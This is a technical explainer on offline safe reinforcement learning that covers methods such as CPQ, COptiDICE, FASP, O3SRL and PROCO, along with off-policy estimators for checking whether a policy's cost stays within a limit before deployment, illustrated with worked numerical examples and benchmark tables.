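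Using total cost also corrects a weakness in RCRL, which considers only the worst violation on a path. RCRL scores a path with violations of 5, 3 and 3 the same as one with 5, 0 and 0, so it gives the agent no incentive to reduce the later violations. Ganai and colleagues add that RCRL may leave the agent outside the feasible set even when it could return. They prove that in deterministic environments, RESPO's optimal policy returns whenever possible, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

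Random outcomes also weaken filters that check one action at a time. A filter might allow any action after which the safest policy would have at most a 5% chance of a violation. Each check is calculated as if the system will take no further risks, but the task policy can propose another risky action as soon as the danger has passed. After ten independent risks of 5%, the chance of at least one violation is about 40%. To predict this combined risk, the designer has to estimate φ^π for the task policy and filter together.

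## Cost estimates learned from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely from stored records. It suits systems such as self-driving cars and industrial plants, where a half-trained policy could cause harm. But it removes the main correction for an underestimated cost, because the new policy doesn't run until training has finished and no new episode reveals the error. The designer also has no recent episode costs for setting the Lagrange multiplier λ.

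### Too much trust in the data, or too little

A critic that bootstraps only from recorded actions doesn't need cost estimates for actions missing from the dataset, but it estimates the cost of the behaviour policy, which collected the data. That estimate is too low for a policy that takes more risks than the behaviour policy and too high for a more cautious one.

Bootstrapping from the new policy's actions estimates the right quantity, but the critic must predict costs for actions that aren't in the dataset. Suppose the logged robots crossed a hazard either at 1 m/s, which took 10 steps, or at 2 m/s, which took 5. A straight line through these two points predicts a cost of 0 at 3 m/s and −5 at 4 m/s. A robot at 4 m/s might skid and spend 20 steps in the hazard, but the dataset has no examples at that speed to correct the prediction. The actor chooses 4 m/s because it looks fast and safe,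 and bootstrapping carries the false value back to earlier states. Forbidding negative predictions would raise the estimate at 4 m/s only to 0. Training several critics may not help either, because they all fit the same two speeds and can extrapolate in the same way.

### Why staying close to mixed data can break the limit

A common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy. Xu and colleagues, who introduced Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ) in 2021, argue that this can conflict with the cost limit. The naive approach they criticise requires the estimated cost to be within the limit and the policy's divergence from the data to be within a small tolerance. If the data mix safe and unsafe behaviour, a policy that matches the data will be partly unsafe too.

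Suppose half of the records at the earlier junction come from a controller that always takes the detour, which costs 0, and half from one that always takes the shortcut, which costs 8. A policy that copies the data has an average cost of 4, which exceeds the limit of 3. If the policy may differ from the data by at most 0.01 in KL divergence, it can reduce the shortcut's share only from 50% to about 43%, for a cost of 3.4, so no policy satisfies both constraints. The designer could delete the unsafe controller's records, but the robot would then learn only the detour and earn a reward of 6. The best policy within the cost limit combines both controllers' actions and earns 7.5.

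A tolerance of 0.032 would resolve the conflict in this example, but it would also allow rarely recorded actions in other states, for which the critic's estimates are poor. Divergence compares how often the policy takes each action with how often it appears in the data, whereas the critic's accuracy depends mainly on whether the action appears at all. CPQ therefore drops the divergence constraint and penalises only unfamiliar actions.

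### CPQ step by step

CPQ first trains a conditional variational autoencoder to recognise familiar actions. One network, the encoder, compresses an action into a short code, given the state, and another, the decoder, reconstructs the action from it. Training makes the codes of recorded actions resemble standard random noise, so an action with an unusual code is probably missing from the data. CPQ then repeats three steps:

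1. The cost critic learns from recorded transitions, with the evaluation operator T^π for its targets. This is the expected SARSA target. At the same time, CPQ raises the cost of any unfamiliar action a_new that the policy proposes, by minimising the average of (Q_c − T^πQ_c)² − αQ_c(s,a_new). The weight α grows until the unfamiliar actions have an average cost of 1.5 times the limit.
2. The reward critic bootstraps only through actions that appear safe. Its target is r + γE[1(Q_c(s′,a′) ≤ d) Q_r(s′,a′)], where the indicator 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
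3. The actor maximises Q_r with the same indicator applied, so an action with a predicted cost above the limit is worth nothing.

With a limit of 3, the third step blocks the shortcut because the shortcut's cost is 8. The robot always takes the detour and loses the extra reward of the best mixture. The limit applies to the policy's average cost, but CPQ checks each action separately. Blocking also works only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If every step earned −1, giving unsafe actions a value of 0 would make them look better than safe ones.

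CPQ has no Lagrange multiplier on cost. In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues found that the raised costs distorted the estimates for nearby recorded actions, and that penalising the policy with them worked poorly. They use the lower estimate from two reward critics but only one cost critic, since taking the lower of two cost estimates would underestimate cost.

Bootstrapping also spreads the raised costs back to earlier steps. If unfamiliar actions add an average of 0.03 to the cost at every step, the estimate rises by 3 at γ = 0.99, which alone reaches the limit at the junction. Xu and colleagues prove that a suitable α raises the estimated costs of unfamiliar actions above the limit. The formula divides by each action's probability in the data, so the proof covers rare actions but not those that never occur. A second theorem guarantees that the policy's *estimated* cost is within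 the limit, but not that its true cost is.

The original tests of CPQ used three simulated robots, with motor torque as the cost. Half of the two million transitions came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ earned more reward than the adapted offline methods while staying within the cost limit of 30. Its cost was sometimes lower than necessary because the detector wrongly classified actions similar to those in the dataset as unfamiliar.

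### COptiDICE: optimising how often each action occurs

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues introduced COptiDICE in 2022. It replaces the cost critic with the policy's state-action distribution d^π(s,a), the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state taking each action. The expected cost is then a weighted sum:

J_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d^π(s,a) c(s,a)

COptiDICE learns the ratio w between this distribution and the dataset's. At the junction, a policy that chooses the detour and the shortcut equally often has ratios of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the detour and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the shortcut. Weighting the old controller's records by these ratios gives the correct cost of 4. The ratios also have to describe a possible policy, so the share of time spent in each state must match the share of arrivals there.

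A few records with large weights make such an average unreliable, so COptiDICE constrains an upper bound instead. The bound is the highest cost estimate under any reweighting of the dataset within a fixed KL divergence of the original. Suppose the shortcut cost 4 in half of its records and 12 in the other half. If the permitted reweighting raises the share of records that cost 12 to 60%, the shortcut's average rises from 8 to 8.8 and the policy's cost from 4 to 4.4.

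This protects against an unlucky sample of the outcomes in the data. If the shortcut can also lead to a crash that nobody recorded, reweighting the records can't account for it. COptiDICE then trains the policy network to imitate the reweighted records. If the imitation is imperfect, the policy can visit different states, and its cost can differ from that of the distribution that met the constraint.

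### What happens when the policies finally run

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tests these methods and several others on the DSRL benchmark, which has 29 tasks with simulated robots and nine with simulated driving. To produce the data, the team trained expert policies under many different cost limits and removed near-duplicate trajectories, so the datasets are more varied than a single cautious operator's logs would be.

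Each method trains offline under three cost limits, with three random seeds each. The final policies then run for 20 episodes in the simulator, so the scores measure their actual cost. The benchmark divides cost by the limit, so a normalized cost above 1 is a violation. It scales reward so that 0 and 1 are roughly the lowest and highest returns seen on the task.

The table covers the 29 robot tasks. BC-All imitates all the data, and BC-Safe imitates only the trajectories within the cost limit. CDT is a sequence model that takes a desired reward and cost as part of its input. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag combine a Lagrange multiplier with offline methods that keep the policy near the data.

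| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 7 of 29 | 0.51 | 3.1 |
| BC-Safe | 23 of 29 | 0.39 | 0.8 |
| CDT | 14 of 29 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| BCQ-Lag | 7 of 29 | 0.57 | 3.2 |
| BEAR-Lag | 5 of 29 | 0.41 | 3.0 |
| CPQ | 11 of 29 | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| COptiDICE | 8 of 29 | 0.42 | 2.6 |

BC-Safe, the method that met the limit most often, has no cost critic. CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit on a task in which a car has to press buttons. On the driving tasks its cost was almost zero, but so was its reward, so it was safe mainly because it made no progress. Liu and colleagues attribute such inconsistency to errors in the learned cost.

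These averages can also hide violations. The limits for the driving tasks are 10, 20 and 40 unsafe steps. A policy that always spends 17 steps in an unsafe state scores 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43, for an average of 0.99. It counts as within the limit even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70%.

### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

Later methods make the cost critic more pessimistic. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DRCORL, which trains several cost critics and adds CAL's margin for disagreement between them. Because the critics can all make the same extrapolation error, DRCORL also keeps the policy near the data. It first trains a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, to imitate the behaviour policy. It then trains a simpler policy network with a penalty for actions that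 are unlikely under the diffusion model.

If half of the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the direction of DRCORL's penalty favours choosing one side, whereas some other measures of closeness favour a broad policy that also covers the space between. The deployed policy is fast because it doesn't need the diffusion model.

DRCORL maximises reward when the pessimistic cost estimate is well below the limit and minimises cost when it is well above. When the estimate is near the limit, it combines the two updates and removes the parts that conflict. Its training loss also raises the predicted cost of every action the policy takes, whether or not the dataset covers that action. Xu and colleagues had avoided this in CPQ because it penalises good actions that the data support.

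On four tasks with speed limits and a cost limit of 10, DRCORL met the cost limit on all four, with rewards between 0.68 and 0.88. None of the six methods it was compared with did. The main ablations vary the cost limit and the strength of the penalty for leaving the data, so they don't show how much the upper bound contributed. The costs of speeding are also easier to learn than those of rare collisions.

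*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to both critics. Its method, FASP, first scores each recorded action by how soon a violation followed it, and labels the action unsafe if the violation came within about 14 steps. An autoencoder generates further examples, including some intended to be unlike the data, and a classifier picks out the unsafe ones. FASP then trains the cost critic to give the unsafe and unfamiliar examples a high average cost, and the reward critic to give them a low average reward.

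FASP's labels describe what happened under the behaviour policy. If a recorded driver approached a wall and braked just in time, FASP labels the approach safe, even though a new policy might not brake. It labels an approach unsafe if the driver crashed because of carelessness, although a better driver could have stopped. A constraint on the average predicted cost can also miss individual errors. For example, two unsafe actions with predicted costs of 0 and 6 meet a required average of 3, but the first is wrongly predicted to be safe.

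FASP nevertheless met the limit on all nine tasks tested, with an average reward of 0.72 and an average cost of 0.08. CDT earned 0.74 but had an average cost of 1.11. The outcome depended heavily on how far ahead FASP looked for violations:

| Steps ahead | Car in a circle: reward | Car in a circle: cost | Ant with a speed limit: reward | Ant with a speed limit: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 2.40 | 1.21 | 2.66 |
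| 6 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Six steps were enough for the car but not for the ant, and 32 steps eliminated the ant's reward. Tao and colleagues found this by running the policies, but a designer who can't run them has to choose the number of steps without knowing which row of the table applies.

### LSPC: choosing only among cautious actions

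*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSPC, a method that makes a policy cautious by limiting the actions it can choose. LSPC trains an autoencoder on the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost, so the decoder learns to turn typical codes into cautious actions. One version of the policy, LSPC-S, picks typical codes at random. The other, LSPC-O, trains a second network to choose the code with the highest reward within a narrow range around the most typical one.

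The cost critic used to compute these weights doesn't estimate LSPC-O's cost. Koirala and colleagues say they train the state value with an asymmetric loss to discourage underestimation, but the loss as printed penalises overestimates more, which encourages underestimation. At the junction, the average in the old controller's records is 2.8. With a weight of 0.9, the printed loss gives a value of about 0.4 from those records, and reversing the sign gives about 10.4. The printed version approximates the most cautious recorded behaviour, much as FISOR does. Its value can be useful for ranking actions, but it is too low as a forecast for a policy that seeks reward.

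LSPC never compares predicted cost with the limit, but Koirala and colleagues prove a bound on the violation. The bound depends on how far the cautious policy is from the learned policy and from the optimal one. If both divergences are 0.01, γ = 0.99 and each step costs at most 1, the bound is about 2,800, which is no more useful than CPO's. For DRCORL, Guo and colleagues prove a similar bound on the increase in cost over the behaviour policy. At the same divergence, this bound is about 1,400, and the behaviour policy may itself exceed the limit.

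In Koirala and colleagues' tests, LSPC-O met the averaged limit on all 28 tasks, with an average reward of 0.54. FISOR also met it on all 28, but its average reward was 0.34. LSPC did much worse in the MoViL comparison, which used a limit of 10 unsafe steps per episode. This may be partly because LSPC-O was already close to that limit in Koirala and colleagues' tests. Its highest cost score on the driving tasks, 0.57, corresponds to nearly 10 unsafe steps per episode, so a slightly different training run could exceed the limit.

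### O3SRL: a bandit in place of cost evaluation

Some earlier offline methods re-evaluate the policy's cost in every round of training in order to adjust λ, and errors can accumulate from round to round. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose O3SRL, which instead chooses λ from a short list. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of finding the best of several options by trying one at a time. Each round has four steps:

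1. The bandit picks one of five values of λ between 0 and 5.
2. O3SRL replaces each recorded reward r with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d), which combines reward and cost in one number.
3. An ordinary offline algorithm updates the current policy ten times with these new rewards.
4. The bandit algorithm, EXP3, adjusts the probability of picking that λ again, based on the policy's estimated value under the combined reward. A low value makes the λ more likely.

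Suppose a policy has a reward of 50 and a cost of 8, against a limit of 5. Its combined value is 50 at λ = 0 and 50 − 5 × (8 − 5) = 35 at λ = 5. The bandit minimizes this value, so it shifts toward λ = 5. If the cost were 4, λ = 5 would give 55, and the bandit would shift toward λ = 0.

O3SRL does not evaluate cost separately, but it still depends on a value estimate. If the true cost is 8 and the critic's combined value reflects a cost of 4, the bandit wrongly drops the penalty. The convergence theorem assumes that the value estimate is correct on average.

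The theorem also applies to an average of the policies from all rounds, but O3SRL returns only the last policy to save memory. Even for the average policy, the proof includes an error term of H/K in the combined objective, where H is the horizon and K is the number of λ values. With H = 100 and K = 5, this term is 20, four times the limit in the main experiment.

Chemingui and colleagues tested O3SRL on the eight DSRL tasks in which a robot runs or circles, with a limit of 5 unsafe steps. CAPS switches between trained policies according to the limit, and CCAC trains a policy that takes the limit as an input. The table compares their results with the earlier scores on the same eight tasks, which are averages over limits of 10, 20 and 40.

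| Method | Within the averaged limits | Within a limit of 5 | Average reward at a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.46 |
| BEAR-Lag | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.46 |
| CPQ | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.30 |
| COptiDICE | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.55 |
| CDT | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.61 |
| LSPC-O | 8 of 8 | not tested | not tested |
| FISOR | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.37 |
| CCAC | not tested | 4 of 8 | 0.59 |
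| CAPS | not tested | 6 of 8 | 0.43 |
| O3SRL | not tested | 8 of 8 | 0.51 |

Under a strict limit, some methods do worse than their averaged scores suggest, most obviously BC-Safe. O3SRL was the only method to meet the limit on every task, and it earned more reward than the other methods that usually met it. O3SRL also met a limit of 10 on six of seven further tasks, compared with five for CAPS and four each for FISOR and CCAC.

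Even O3SRL's perfect score is an average over three training runs. On a task where a drone had to fly quickly between boundaries, its mean cost was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so two of the policies must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the limit. A user who trained only once could have deployed that third policy.

The maximum value of λ also matters. With a maximum of 2 instead of 5, O3SRL exceeded the cost limit on five of the eight tasks, and its cost on one of them was 13 times the limit. With a maximum of 10, it was safe but usually earned less reward. Again, the designer needs test episodes to know which maximum is large enough.

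O3SRL returns a policy without an estimate of its cost, and the user can't work out the cost from the combined value alone. At λ = 5, a combined value of 35 could mean a reward of 50 with a cost 3 above the limit, or a reward of 40 with a cost 1 above it. To estimate the cost before deployment, the user needs a separate evaluation on the logged data, which is subject to the errors that O3SRL was designed to avoid during training.

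### Datasets in which nothing goes wrong

All of these methods need examples of harm, but a careful operator may have recorded very few. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets with no violations, or with at most 100 unsafe transitions. If every recorded cost is 0, a critic that predicts 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly, because its bootstrapped target is always 0 + γ × 0. Every member of an ensemble would predict 0 too, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

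The records can still contain dangerous states. Suppose a human operator stops a test car whenever it gets too close to a wall. The last recorded state may be 15 m from the wall at 20 m/s, from which the car's own brakes can't prevent a crash. Its recorded cost is 0 because the operator intervened, but the new policy will drive without an operator. CPQ would raise the cost of unfamiliar actions in that state, but the recorded actions would still look safe.

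The method that Xue and colleagues propose, PROCO, generates the missing violations in simulation:

1. A large language model writes a cost function from a description of the task and its safety rule. Its instructions are to be cautious and to label states near a violation as unsafe too.
2. PROCO checks the function against the data. It should flag every known unsafe record and an acceptable share of the safe ones. If it doesn't, the language model tries again.
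3. Several networks learn from the dataset how actions change the state.
4. Starting from recorded states, PROCO simulates short futures under the current policy with added noise. It keeps those in which the cost function reports a violation.
5. A safety critic learns from the real and simulated transitions. For simulated ones, it uses the most dangerous next state that any of the networks predicts.

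An existing offline method can then train with these safety values. Xue and colleagues report that adding PROCO to several methods substantially reduced violations on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with only safe data.

The cautious cost function shortens the simulations. If PROCO labels everything within 5 m of the wall as unsafe, a car that can no longer avoid the wall reaches an unsafe state sooner, so prediction errors accumulate over fewer steps. In Xue and colleagues' bound, the error grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose a safe state has a value of −1 and an unsafe one 25, γ = 0.99, and each simulated step adds an error of 1. If a violation is 10 steps away, the bound guarantees a safety value of at least 13, so the critic correctly classifies the state as dangerous. At 30 steps, the guaranteed minimum falls to about −4, and the critic could classify a state as safe even though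 a violation is unavoidable.

PROCO still has to extrapolate, because its networks learn the car's motion from data without crashes and then predict how crashes happen. One of the theorems assumes that the true next state is always among the networks' predictions. This can fail if the dataset contains no skids, since all the networks may predict that the car will stop in time. The cost function is also hard to check without unsafe records, because safe data can show that it flags too many states but not that it misses a hazard.

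## Estimating a policy's cost before running it

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's reward or cost from a log of another policy's behavior. A designer can use it to estimate whether a finished policy's cost is within the limit before anyone runs it. This is easier than learning a policy because, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the log only has to cover the situations that this one policy would encounter.

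If a filter will replace some of the network's actions, every probability π(a|s) in this section has to describe the network and filter together.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to logged episodes that the target policy would be more likely to produce. If π_b is the behaviour policy, an episode's weight up to step t is

W_t = product of π(a_k|s_k) / π_b(a_k|s_k) for k = 0 to t

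For episodes of H steps, the trajectory version of the estimate applies the final weight to the total cost, and the per-step version weights each cost separately:

Trajectory: average of W_{H−1} × (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)

Per-step: average of W₀c₀ + γW₁c₁ + γ²W₂c₂ + …

The per-step version usually has lower variance because it ignores actions taken after a cost occurred, which can't have affected it.

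At the earlier junction, the weights are the same as COptiDICE's ratios, so a shortcut record has a weight of 5. These records make up a tenth of the log, and the detour has zero safety cost, so the estimate is 0.1 × 5 × 8 = 4, which is correct.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the main assumptions for evaluating a policy from logged data. An action must have the same effect whichever policy chooses it. The behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take. The logged actions must not depend on relevant information missing from the log. Human data often violate this last assumption. If drivers brake for pedestrians that the sensors don't record, braking will appear to cause accidents.

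Missing actions are especially dangerous when estimating costs. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) show in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that missing actions make the average estimate too low if returns are never negative. Underestimating reward is cautious, but underestimating cost makes a policy look safer than it is. If the old controller had never taken the shortcut, the estimate at the junction would be 0 instead of 4.

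### What happens over 20 steps

Suppose an episode has 20 steps, the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the target policy always chooses the first. A logged episode matches the target policy with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching episode has a weight of 1,048,576, and every other episode has a weight of 0.

With 1,000 logged episodes, there is a 99.9% chance that none matches. The trajectory estimate and its sample variance are then both 0, whatever the true cost, so a standard confidence interval would run from 0 to 0. If one episode does match and its cost is 25, the estimate jumps to about 26,000. The estimator is unbiased because these rare, huge values balance the zeros on average over many datasets, but the designer has only one.

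The per-step version works for early costs but not for later ones:

| Step | Weight of a matching record | Expected matches in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.001 |

If the target policy always crashes at step 15, the estimate will almost certainly omit the crash.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which adds some bias but reduces variance. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the per-step weighted version as the most practical of the importance sampling estimators. Weighting doesn't solve the problem here, because the trajectory version divides zero by zero when no episode matches, and when only one matches, the estimate is that episode's cost.

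More episodes match when the policies are similar. If the behaviour policy took the target's action 90% of the time, about 122 of 1,000 episodes would match the target's actions for all 20 steps. But Safety Gym episodes have 1,000 steps, so the behaviour policy would have to take the target's action 99.9% of the time for even 37% of them to match.

### Tight intervals and rare costs

Rare, severe costs make the estimate unreliable even when many logged episodes match the target policy. Suppose 100 episodes match and have equal weight. In 99% of its episodes, the policy has a cost of about 1, with a standard deviation of 1. In the other 1%, it crashes at a cost of 1,000, so its true average cost is about 11.

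As with the rarely visited room, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 episodes contains a crash. In that case, the estimate is about 1 and the usual 95% upper confidence limit is about 1.2. The interval is narrow only because the crashes are missing, and its error rate is 37% rather than the supposed 5%. If only one episode in a million matched, as in the 20-step example, the designer would need about 100 million logged episodes to expect one matching crash.

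*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) gives another reason to distrust such intervals: the variance also has to be estimated from the weighted records. If actions are normally distributed and the target policy's standard deviation is at least √2 times the behaviour policy's, the weights have infinite variance. The sample variance is still finite, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

### Fitted Q evaluation

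Fitted Q evaluation, or FQE, avoids multiplying weights together. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it as a way to check whether a policy meets its constraints. It has three steps:

1. For each logged transition, compute y = c + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where Q is the current cost estimate and π(s′) is the action the target policy would take next.
2. Fit a new Q to these targets by ordinary regression.
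3. Repeat many times, then average Q over the starting states and the target policy's first actions.

This is the expected SARSA target with the policy held fixed. In the 20-step example, suppose both actions always lead to the same next state, as when a robot in a corridor chooses only how carefully to move. At each step, about 500 of the 1,000 records contain the action the target policy would take. FQE can estimate the cost of each step from these records and add them up, even though no whole episode matches the target policy.

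FQE assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the future, that the data cover the target policy's states and actions, and that the network can represent the targets. If we ignore the error from stopping after finitely many rounds, Le and colleagues' bound on the error is

√γ / (1 − γ)^(3/2) × √β × (2e + ε)

β measures how poorly the data cover the states and actions that policies could reach, e is the network's approximation error, and ε is the sampling error. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is about 1,000. Even with perfect coverage (β = 1) and unlimited data (ε = 0), an approximation error of 0.001 allows an error of 2 in the cost, compared with a converted limit of 2.5.

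FQE typically fails when it has to extrapolate. If the logged robots never drove at 4 m/s, FQE has to estimate the cost at that speed from other data, as a cost critic would during training. The policy's training may also have searched for low-cost actions, even though FQE doesn't. If training and evaluation use the same log, the policy will tend to favour actions whose costs appear too low in that log, so the designer should reserve some data for evaluation.

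### FQE inside constrained training

Le and colleagues also used FQE to train policies under constraints. In each round, an offline algorithm learns a policy for the current multipliers, FQE estimates the policy's costs, and the multipliers shift weight towards constraints whose estimated cost is above the limit. The method returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The first test used an 8 × 8 grid of ice with holes. The log contained 5,000 trajectories from a policy that followed the shortest path but made random mistakes. The limit on the probability of falling into a hole was 0.1, about three quarters of the logged policy's rate. The learned policy stayed within this limit in test runs, and its performance on the main objective approached that of an agent trained online without the constraint.

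The second test was a racing game with images as input. The log had about 94,000 transitions. Braking and distance from the centre of the lane were each limited to 75% of an unconstrained agent's level. The policy exceeded the braking limit in the first few rounds but later met both limits while driving about as well as the unconstrained agent.

Le and colleagues then compared FQE with per-step importance sampling and two doubly robust estimators, using random subsets of each log. On the grid, FQE was about as accurate as the doubly robust estimators. In the racing game, it was much more accurate than all three. This comparison used only one policy in each environment, so it doesn't show how often FQE would estimate an unsafe policy's cost as below the limit.

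The experiments are better evidence than the method's safety theorem. As printed, the theorem allows a policy to exceed its limit by at least twice the largest possible one-step cost. On the grid, where a fall has a cost of 1, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of falling is therefore 2.1, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The evaluations in every round are what Chemingui and colleagues designed O3SRL to avoid.

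### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts with a cost model, such as the output of FQE, and uses importance weights to correct its errors. Jiang and Li's version works backwards through each episode:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × ( c_t + γV_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t,a_t) )

Q̂ is the cost model, V̂ is its average over the target policy's actions, and ρ_t is the weight for one action.

Suppose that at the junction, the model predicts a cost of 6 for the shortcut instead of the true 8. The model alone would estimate the new policy's cost at 3, exactly at the limit. But each shortcut record has an error of 2 and a weight of 5, and these records make up a tenth of the log. The correction is 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1, which raises the estimate to the correct value of 4. If the model were right and the weights wrong, the errors would be zero and the estimate would again be 4.

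The model also reduces noise. With importance sampling alone, each record contributes either 0 or 40, with a standard deviation of 12. The doubly robust estimator changes these contributions to 3 or 13, which lowers the standard deviation to 3, so it needs only one sixteenth as many records for the same precision.

For the estimate to be unbiased, both the target policy and the cost model must be independent of the records used for the correction. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the log into parts, correcting each part with a model trained on the others, and averaging the results. In their Mountain Car tests, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than either kind of importance sampling. Thomas and Brunskill later extended the estimator in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, often reducing mean squared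 error by orders of magnitude.

Long horizons remain a problem. In the 20-step example, almost no record has a non-zero weight after step 10, so errors in the model's later predictions go uncorrected. Jiang and Li also prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when each state contains the whole history. If chance at the end of an episode gives its cost a standard deviation of 15, any unbiased estimate from 1,000 logged episodes has a standard deviation of at least 15 × √(2²⁰/1,000), or about 490, even with a perfect cost model.

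### Density ratios

The limit is less severe if different histories lead to the same state. Density-ratio methods, often called DICE methods, make use of this by weighting states and actions instead of whole histories. As in COptiDICE, the weight w is the target policy's share of time in a state and action divided by the share in the data:

J_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E_D[ w(s,a) × c ]

If we ignore discounting, w is about 2 at every step in the corridor, where both actions lead to the same state, rather than a million. But if each sequence of actions leads to a different state, w reaches a million at step 20 and the advantage disappears.

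*DualDICE* (2019) learns the ratio without knowing the behaviour policy. It finds a function ν that minimises

½ E_D[ (ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)])² ] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

where a′ and a₀ are the target policy's actions. At the minimum, the difference inside the squared term equals w. This derivation requires γ < 1, while the method in *GenDICE* (2020) also works at γ = 1.

DICE methods assume that the data include every state and action the target policy visits, that the state contains all relevant information, and that the network can represent the ratio. The ratio can be hard to learn when the states are images.

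### Which estimator is most accurate?

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight environments and found no clear winner. It measured how often each estimator's error came within 10% of the best. MAGIC, which combines FQE with a doubly robust correction, scored highest at 30%. FQE alone scored 23.7%, a density-ratio method 19%, and the best pure importance-sampling method 4.7%.

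FQE did best with limited data and large differences between policies. Hybrid methods did better when the model omitted important information. The density-ratio method was competitive over long horizons in small environments but could do worse than other direct methods with image inputs. Every kind of estimator did worse when horizons were longer or the policies differed more.

More recent results favour learned models on DOPE, a set of long control tasks from *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021). According to *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025), energy-based models of how actions change the state significantly outperformed earlier methods on these tasks. Researchers are still studying how to choose an estimator, as in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

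These benchmarks measure reward, and two of DOPE's three metrics concern ranking. One of them, rank correlation, measures whether the estimates put policies in the right order. As with the multiplier update, the right order is not enough to tell whether a policy meets a cost limit. If every estimate is 10 too low, the ranking is perfect, but policies with true costs of 27 and 35 both appear to meet a limit of 25.

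Even ranking policies is unreliable when they differ from the one that produced the log. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for two algorithms that stay close to the behaviour policy, but quite low on the hardest tasks for an algorithm without that restriction. A designer who chooses the candidate with the lowest estimated cost therefore has to worry especially about unusual policies, whose costs may be underestimated the most.

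### Confidence bounds

A confidence bound can show whether there is enough data to support a decision. Standard bounds fail with importance sampling because the weights can be so large. Thomas and colleagues tested several bounds on 100,000 Mountain Car trajectories of 20 steps. The weighted return could in theory exceed two billion, but the largest observed value was about 316. The average was 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1.

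| Method | 95% lower bound on expected return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

Their method replaces every weighted return above a threshold b with b. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the new average is also a lower bound on the original. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected return is at least

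Ȳ − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n )

where Ȳ and V are the mean and variance of the n capped values. A separate twentieth of the data determines b. The bound requires independent episodes and an environment that doesn't change, but not normally distributed returns.

In a simulator based on a large company's website, a new advertising policy received 0.086 clicks per visitor, compared with 0.0765 for the old one. The bound needed two million trajectories to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better.

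Capping large values would lower a cost estimate, so it could understate the cost. The designer can instead apply the bound to the unused cost. If an episode can cost at most 1,000, the return becomes (1,000 − cost)/1,000, and a lower bound L on the expected return gives an upper bound of 1,000 × (1 − L) on the expected cost. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) uses a similar shift to obtain upper bounds.

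This version handles missing data correctly. If none of the 1,000 episodes in the 20-step example matches, every weighted return is 0, so L can't be positive and the upper bound on cost is the maximum possible. Ordinary importance sampling would estimate the cost as 0.

However, the shifted bound needs a lot of data. Suppose the true cost is 20, the limit is 25, and episode costs have a standard deviation of 15. L has to reach 0.975 when the true return is 0.98. This takes about 2,100 episodes from the target policy, or roughly 300,000 if the returns are multiplied by importance weights with a variance of just 1.

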